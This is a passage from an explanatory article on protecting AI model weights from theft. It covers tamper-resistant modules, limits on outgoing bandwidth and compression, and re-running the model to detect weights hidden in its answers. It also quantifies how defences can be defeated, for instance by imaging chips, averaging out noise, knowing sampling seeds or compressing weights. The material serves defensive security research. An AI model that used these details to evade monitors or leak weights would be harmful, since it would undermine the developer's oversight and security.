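Gekker and colleagues want the module to resist OC5 attackers, the most capable states, so they call for a specification that is stricter than FIPS 140-3 and covers physical intrusion, electromagnetic emissions and power consumption.

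Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices certified at the top level of FIPS 140, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best protective cases available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues add that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper. They would call a case "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker could afford to defeat it, and "tamper-resistant" if some could. By that standard, the best current cases are probably only tamper-resistant against states.

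Designers can detect an intrusion in several ways. They can embed a fine wire mesh in the wall of the case and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. They can also send radio waves around inside the case and look for changes in the reflections. These sensors need a battery to protect the module while it is in storage or in transit.

Another method derives the key from the case. No two meshes are alike, so the module can measure tiny variations in its own mesh and turn them into a secret number. If someone damages the mesh, the module can't reproduce the number or decrypt anything that depends on it. This works without a battery, but measuring the mesh may take seconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a design that gets its key from the mesh at start-up and then uses it as an alarm.

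When an HSM detects tampering, it has to erase only a few small secrets. Overwriting a 48-gigabyte memory stack at 1.6 terabytes a second would take about 30 milliseconds, provided that the stack still had power. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so this might be too slow. If the weights stayed encrypted in memory, the module could erase just the key. Naskar's proposed design for small devices keeps them encrypted, but it doesn't yet detect altered weights, and it leaves attacks that measure power consumption or electromagnetic emissions out of scope.

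Some of the necessary technology may already exist in secret. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo notes that the US government has withheld some of its anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive, and urges the government to license or release what AI hardware needs. Doing so could save developers years of work, though companies outside the United States might not benefit.

### How long would it take, and is it worth it?

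Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. The estimates come from a chapter in a 2023 book on data protection and encryption, so they may not account for the heat and size of an AI accelerator. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years away.

They also suggest a target slowdown of less than 10%. To meet it, a new inference chip would first have to come close to the speed of NVIDIA's, which may be harder than adding the security features. Few companies have managed this, even without a sealed case.

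In the exercise behind their paper, experts ranked the SWM eighth for importance. That rank is not very precise, because fourteen people took part in the workshop and the top mark was worth 100 points while the next one down was worth only 10. If one more participant had given the SWM the top mark instead of the second-highest, it would have moved up to about fifth.

The SWM did much worse on cost-effectiveness and missed the top ten. The researchers divided each project's importance score by the effort it would take, then by the number of existing efforts plus one. The SWM scored 0.03. Of the 20 projects with published scores, two others tied with it and only confidential computing (the use of TEEs) scored lower. An online library of security advice came first with 2.29, although its importance score was only a quarter of the SWM's.

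The formula favours easy projects that few people are working on, so it is a better guide for a small research group than for a government or a large AI company. An advice library, however cheap, can't replace secure hardware for stopping the most capable states.

### The missing theory

Even a perfect module would need an interface that doesn't gradually leak the model. Cryptographers solved this problem for signatures by first defining "safe" to mean that an attacker can't sign a new message, no matter how many signatures they have seen. They then showed that breaking certain schemes would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. According to Gekker and colleagues, no equivalent body of work exists for AI inference.

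It isn't obvious how to define security for an accelerator that keeps a model's weights inside and releases only its answers. The definition could require that nobody can work out the exact weights from the answers. That might be achievable, but it would be too weak, because a rival could have a model with different weights that does the same work. A stricter definition could require that nobody can use the answers to train a model that is nearly as good. A useful model probably can't meet that standard, because good answers are also good training examples.

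A more realistic aim is to limit how much an attacker learns from each answer. Researchers would need a way to measure this, and counting bits doesn't work well, because a page of random digits contains more information, in the technical sense, than a page of clear mathematical proof, but a model can learn far more from the proof.

### Limits on what the module returns

Gekker and colleagues suggest several ways to make extraction harder, and each would make the service worse for some users:

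| Limit | How it helps | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Return only the likeliest tokens, without scores for all the others | Hides numbers that can reveal part of the weights | A detailed measure of how confident the model is |
| Withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning | Gives a distiller less to train on | The chance to check how the model reached an answer |
| Add random noise to the output | Makes exact calculations about the weights harder | Some accuracy |
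| Look for suspicious patterns of questions | May catch an extraction attempt early | Privacy, and access if the system wrongly blocks them |

The first limit, withholding the scores a model gives to possible tokens, takes the least away from users. Suppose a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens and gives each one a two-byte score. The full list of scores takes up 200,000 bytes for every token of the answer, while the chosen token takes about two. Most chatbot users would never notice that the scores were missing. This limit makes attacks like the one Carlini and colleagues carried out much harder, but it does little against distillation, which needs only the text.

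Noise is harder to get right because an attacker can average it out. If the true score is 2.0 and the module adds a random error of about 0.5, someone who asks the same question 10,000 times can reduce the error to about 0.005. To prevent this, the module would have to give the same noisy answer every time or limit the number of questions. Gekker and colleagues point to differential privacy, a mathematical way to calculate how much noise is needed to hide a piece of information. For a model that writes text, noise means sometimes choosing a less likely word, which may be harmless in a poem but can break a computer program, where even one wrong character can cause a failure.

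Monitoring is the function least suited to the module. The module receives prompts without any information about which customers sent them, and an attacker can spread questions over many accounts and modules. The developer's ordinary servers are better placed to detect patterns, and monitoring there keeps the module simple.

Gekker and colleagues accept that distillation remains an open problem for many uses, and that the SWM can't reach its full potential until someone solves it. But the module would still be valuable without a solution. For example, a company could use it to protect a model that only a few vetted employees are allowed to query, since outsiders couldn't collect the model's answers.

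### What the SL5 draft asks for

Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator with many of the same protections, but one that can still run different programs:

| | Secure weight module | SL5 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| What it can run | A fixed set of inference operations | Any program that the company has tested and signed |
| What it is for | Inference, and possibly a few other functions | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research |
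| The server's access to memory | Only through the small interface | The accelerator decides, and the server can't override it |
| Physical protection | A tamper-resistant case around the whole device | Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted |

The SL5 accelerator would get its identity from a key the manufacturer builds into the chip. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would block the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. After the calculation, it would encrypt the results before letting the server read that memory again. Accelerators would also check each other's identities directly, so a compromised server couldn't introduce a fake accelerator.

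This design is more useful to an AI company than an SWM because it also protects weights during training. But more can go wrong, since every signed program has to be safe both alone and in combination with the others. The manufacturer also has to be trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who altered the chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypassed every other protection.

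Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, already has some of these features. Unlike NVIDIA's Blackwell, it doesn't rely on the server's main processor for protection. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware guards against composition attacks by checking that tasks run in the approved order.

Ascend-CC is evidence that the software side of the SL5 requirements can be met, but tamper protection is a separate problem. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by 2028 or 2029. They advise AI companies to approach chip makers early in the design of new chips, because hardware security features take years to develop.

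### Models built into silicon

A chip maker can also build the weights into the chip itself. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has made a chip whose circuits contain an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Taalas did this for speed rather than secrecy, since Meta has published those weights. The same approach might seem ideal for storing a secret model's weights, because there is no file to copy.

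An accelerator built this way would help against remote attackers. If the chip had no command for reading out its weights, someone who took over the server could only ask the model questions. The designers would also have to close off the test circuits that factories use to find defects. O'Gara and colleagues note that the methods manufacturers use to investigate faulty chips also help attackers inspect working ones.

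Storing the weights as physical patterns in the chip would not stop someone who had it from reading them. A thief could strip the chip down layer by layer and photograph the patterns with an electron microscope. Enthusiasts have recovered code from old games consoles in a similar way. As a rough estimate, if the chip measures 800 square millimetres and the thief needs one pixel for every 10 nanometres, each layer takes 8 trillion pixels. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would image a layer in about nine days. The thief would then have to work out which pattern stands for which weight, but only once for each chip design.

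A model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 350 such chips, each holding a different part of the weights. One microscope would take nearly nine years to photograph a single layer of every chip, but 50 microscopes could do it in just over two months, which a state could afford. Fixing weights in silicon therefore makes reading them out slow and expensive, but not impossible.

These chips would be worse than an SWM in one respect, because they can't erase their weights. The only effective response to an alarm would be to destroy the chip, so every false alarm would be expensive. The developer would also have to shred old chips, since each one would remain a readable copy of part of the model. And the factory would have the weights before the developer received any chips, because it needs the patterns to print the chips.

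## Can the size of the weights be used to keep them in?

Weights are harder to guard than a root key in almost every way, but their size gives the defender one advantage. A thief can send out a 32-byte key in a single short message, but a terabyte of weights takes much longer to send. A developer that limits how much data can leave a building therefore limits how fast anyone can steal the weights over the network, however the thief got in.

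An HSM blocks the export of its key. For weights, a hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data can partly replace that block, because the weights are so large. A terabyte takes 11.6 days to leave at 1 megabyte a second, and about three years at 10 kilobytes a second. A 32-byte key would pass through the slower limit in three milliseconds, so ICANN couldn't protect the DNS root key this way.

A 2024 forum post described the idea in detail. Its author gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence. The author later became somewhat less hopeful because developers had started to favour smaller models, though models as large as Kimi K3 have since appeared.

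### The Weight Enclave

The SL5 draft relies on this kind of limit to protect running models. One of its controls, *Isolation of System Components*, requires a developer to put every system that needs direct access to the weights, whether for research, training or inference, into a Weight Enclave. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility and run only authorised software. Enclaves can't be linked directly, so developers move data too large for the outbound limit between them on encrypted drives.

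The draft calls these enclaves air-gapped, but they still take in code and requests and send out answers across a guarded boundary. Another control, *Prevent Exfiltration*, requires hardware at that boundary to cap the outgoing data. An intruder who took over a server could switch off a software limit running on it, but the hardware cap still works even if the intruder controls every server in the enclave undetected. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so customers can still send in long documents at full speed.

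The cap has to cover the total amount of data that leaves the enclave. If 10,000 servers each had their own limit of 10 kilobytes a second, together they could send out a terabyte in under three hours. The output of separate enclaves with copies of the same model adds up in the same way, so a developer should divide one cap among them.

*Prevent Exfiltration* assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and requires other controls where they aren't. It doesn't say how low the cap on outgoing data should be. *Open Questions* lists the exact thresholds as unresolved because they depend on the size of the model and the attackers a developer expects.

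### How low should the limit be?

A limit on the rate of outgoing data gives the developer time to notice a theft and stop it, so the right limit depends partly on how long intruders go unnoticed. DigiNotar's staff first noticed false certificates 32 days after the break-in. In that time, a thief could take about 2.8 terabytes at 1 megabyte a second, which is more than all of Kimi K3. At 10 kilobytes a second, the thief would get about 28 gigabytes, less than 2% of the model.

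Compression weakens these figures. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. For a one-terabyte model, that changes the arithmetic as follows:

| What has to leave | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 62.5 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 17 hours | 72 days |
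| 10 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |

At the highest compression, the stricter limit delays an attacker only as long as the looser one does when the weights are uncompressed. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing, rather than on the size of the file it stores. Some models can probably be compressed less than others. Kimi K3, for example, already stores most of its parameters in about half a byte each.

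The same paper still calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. It also suggests limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre, so that the servers with the weights can't send large amounts of data to the servers that deal with users.

### When the answers add up to the size of the model

Suppose a service produces 100,000 tokens a second across all its users, at about 4 bytes each. It sends out 400 kilobytes a second, or a terabyte in about 29 days. The developer can't cap outgoing data below that rate without making customers wait. A thief who could use only 1% of this traffic would need almost eight years to send out a terabyte, but a simple cap doesn't hold the thief to 1%, because it counts bytes without distinguishing answers from pieces of the model.

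As one remedy, *Prevent Exfiltration* suggests sending out less data by removing the model's step-by-step reasoning from its answers. If this removes four-fifths of the tokens in the example, the service needs to send only 80 kilobytes a second, and sending out a terabyte at that rate would take 145 days.

For internal research, the developer can keep the systems that handle a lot of data inside the enclave and send out only summaries. The strongest model might write a plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave would carry it out. This would suit a company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff, because a research plan is tiny compared with the weights.

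The developer can also compress the text. Two identical copies of a small language model, one inside the enclave and one outside, predict each next token, and the enclave sends just enough bits to identify the token that came next. A token that the small model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Most tokens in an answer are fairly predictable, so the average token takes few bits. The small model should be one whose theft would do little harm, since a copy sits outside the enclave.

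Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. An ordinary small model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Versions adapted to particular topics reduced it to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the version from the prompt alone. A token normally takes about two bytes in this kind of system, so at 10% it takes less than 2 bits. Even at 2 bits per token, the example service would need only 25 kilobytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte would take about 15 months to leave.

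The method is fragile because both copies of the small model have to make exactly the same predictions. Processors don't always round numbers the same way, and one small difference can garble the rest of a message.

For the most capable models, Rinberg and colleagues propose an even tighter channel. The strong model stays inside and answers only yes or no, so each answer takes one bit, while a weaker model outside asks the questions and writes the reply. In tests with two Anthropic models, the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus, ten answers let Haiku solve 23% to 72% of the problems in easier sets and 7% to 38% in harder sets, counting only problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve.

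Those results make the method look better than it is. Much of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On one set of school maths problems, Haiku fixed 23% of its failures when Opus answered its questions and 19% when it answered them itself. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering, which it couldn't do for a real customer. For now, ordinary compression looks more useful.

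### Checking answers by running the model again

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights much better if the developer also checks that the outgoing text is what the model would have written. An intruder who controls an inference server could try to hide data in ordinary-looking answers (steganography). In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose to detect this by running the model a second time.

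The check works because a second server should be able to reproduce the model's choice of words. Software picks each token using the model's probabilities and a number calculated from a starting value called a seed. Suppose the model gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. The software assigns "cat" the numbers from 0 to 0.6, "dog" those from 0.6 to 0.9, and "fox" those from 0.9 to 1. If the seed produces 0.72, the software picks "dog". A second server with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick "dog" too.

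The system has four steps:

1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample from the log and runs the model on it.
3. For each token, the trusted server compares the recorded choice with the one the seed should have produced.
4. Security staff investigate answers with differences that they can't explain.

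The second run takes less computing time than the first because the trusted server already has the finished answer and can check every token in a single pass instead of producing them one by one. The server also needs to check only a small share of the traffic. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them contained hidden data, a random check of one message in a thousand would include about 5,000 of them a day.

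Uncompromised servers also produce some differences, because of the same rounding problem that makes compression fragile. The result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which a processor adds the numbers, and that order can change with the number of users it is serving. If "cat" gets 59.99% on one run and 60.01% on the next, and the seed produces exactly 0.6, the two runs produce different words. So the trusted server accepts a token if rounding could plausibly explain it. A small amount of data can still be hidden within this tolerance.

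Rinberg and colleagues measured how much room was left for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and found that it was less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic, with a false-positive rate below 1%. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The same slowdown would lengthen the 29 days in the earlier example to nearly 16 years. The 0.5% is an upper limit, and they expect a real thief to get much less.

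The guarantee holds only if the trusted server and the log are sound, the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check, and every outgoing message belongs to a real request. The calculation also leaves out physical theft and side channels, such as leaks through the timing of messages.

### Raising an alarm without crying wolf

The 2025 paper left developers to decide how to combine evidence from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that this choice matters a great deal. They used the 2025 paper's method to classify tokens and raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. In tests on four models, this rule flagged almost every sequence of 250 honest answers and missed every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seeds.

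Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when suspicious differences appear more often than in honest traffic, and otherwise falls or stays the same. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. With these settings, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the system runs. This limit holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay like those used to set up the method, so a developer may have to recalibrate after an update.

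The new method caught all the simulated intruders who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seeds were harder to catch. The method detected every leak of about 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it missed leaks of 0.030 bits per token throughout the 250 answers. Developers therefore have good reason to guard the seeds as well.

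The missed leaks were on a mixture-of-experts model, the design that most of the largest models use. The two mixture-of-experts models tested produced three to four times as many differences per token without any leak as the two dense models did, which makes differences caused by a leak harder to spot. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

Even the missed leaks would carry weights out very slowly. At 0.03 bits per token, the example service would take more than 80 years to leak a terabyte. But a 32-byte key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, which the service produces in less than a tenth of a second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also say that these rates may be slow enough to protect weights but not small secrets.

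A cap on outbound data conflicts with envelope encryption, which leaves the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who had already copied them would only need to get the 32-byte data key out of the enclave, and no practical cap would stop that. A developer that relies on a cap should therefore keep the encrypted copies behind one too. The loader should also erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights.

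### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which slow outgoing data transfers from the systems that hold weights. Security staff can also block a transfer that looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. To set any limit, the company first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it says also improved its ability to detect attacks.

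The later descriptions are more modest. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the controls make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, and it repeated this in April for Claude Mythos Preview. The controls were still among the ten security measures Anthropic listed in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. None of these documents gives a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take hours or years.

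Anthropic has also been working on isolation and on checking answers. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon. It had postponed most of the physical security measures meant to go with that isolation.

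By the same date, Anthropic had a prototype running on its live service that checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. For this work, it began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. This is good evidence that a large service can run such checks, but Anthropic hasn't said what share of its answers it checks or how much hidden data could still get through.

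### Drives, misuse and training across sites

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so the enclave still needs guards, escorts and strict rules for every drive that leaves.

A cap also does little against misuse. If an intruder got the model to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, the description might take up only a few kilobytes, which would leave in under a second even at the strictest limit in the table. Distillation needs more data, but far less than stealing the weights. A billion tokens are about 4 gigabytes, which the example service sends out in less than three hours. Running the model again wouldn't help in either case, because the answers are genuine.

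An upload limit hinders the developer most when it wants to train one model at several sites. A courier who delivers a 20-terabyte drive in a day averages more than 200 megabytes a second, which is fast enough to send a finished model to another enclave. But sites that train a model together usually have to exchange updates throughout the run, and they can't wait a day for each one.

*Open Questions* does not settle whether a long-distance link could be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can't, the ban on direct links could rule out this kind of training. The developer would then have to build one site large enough for the whole run, or find a training method that rarely requires the sites to exchange data.
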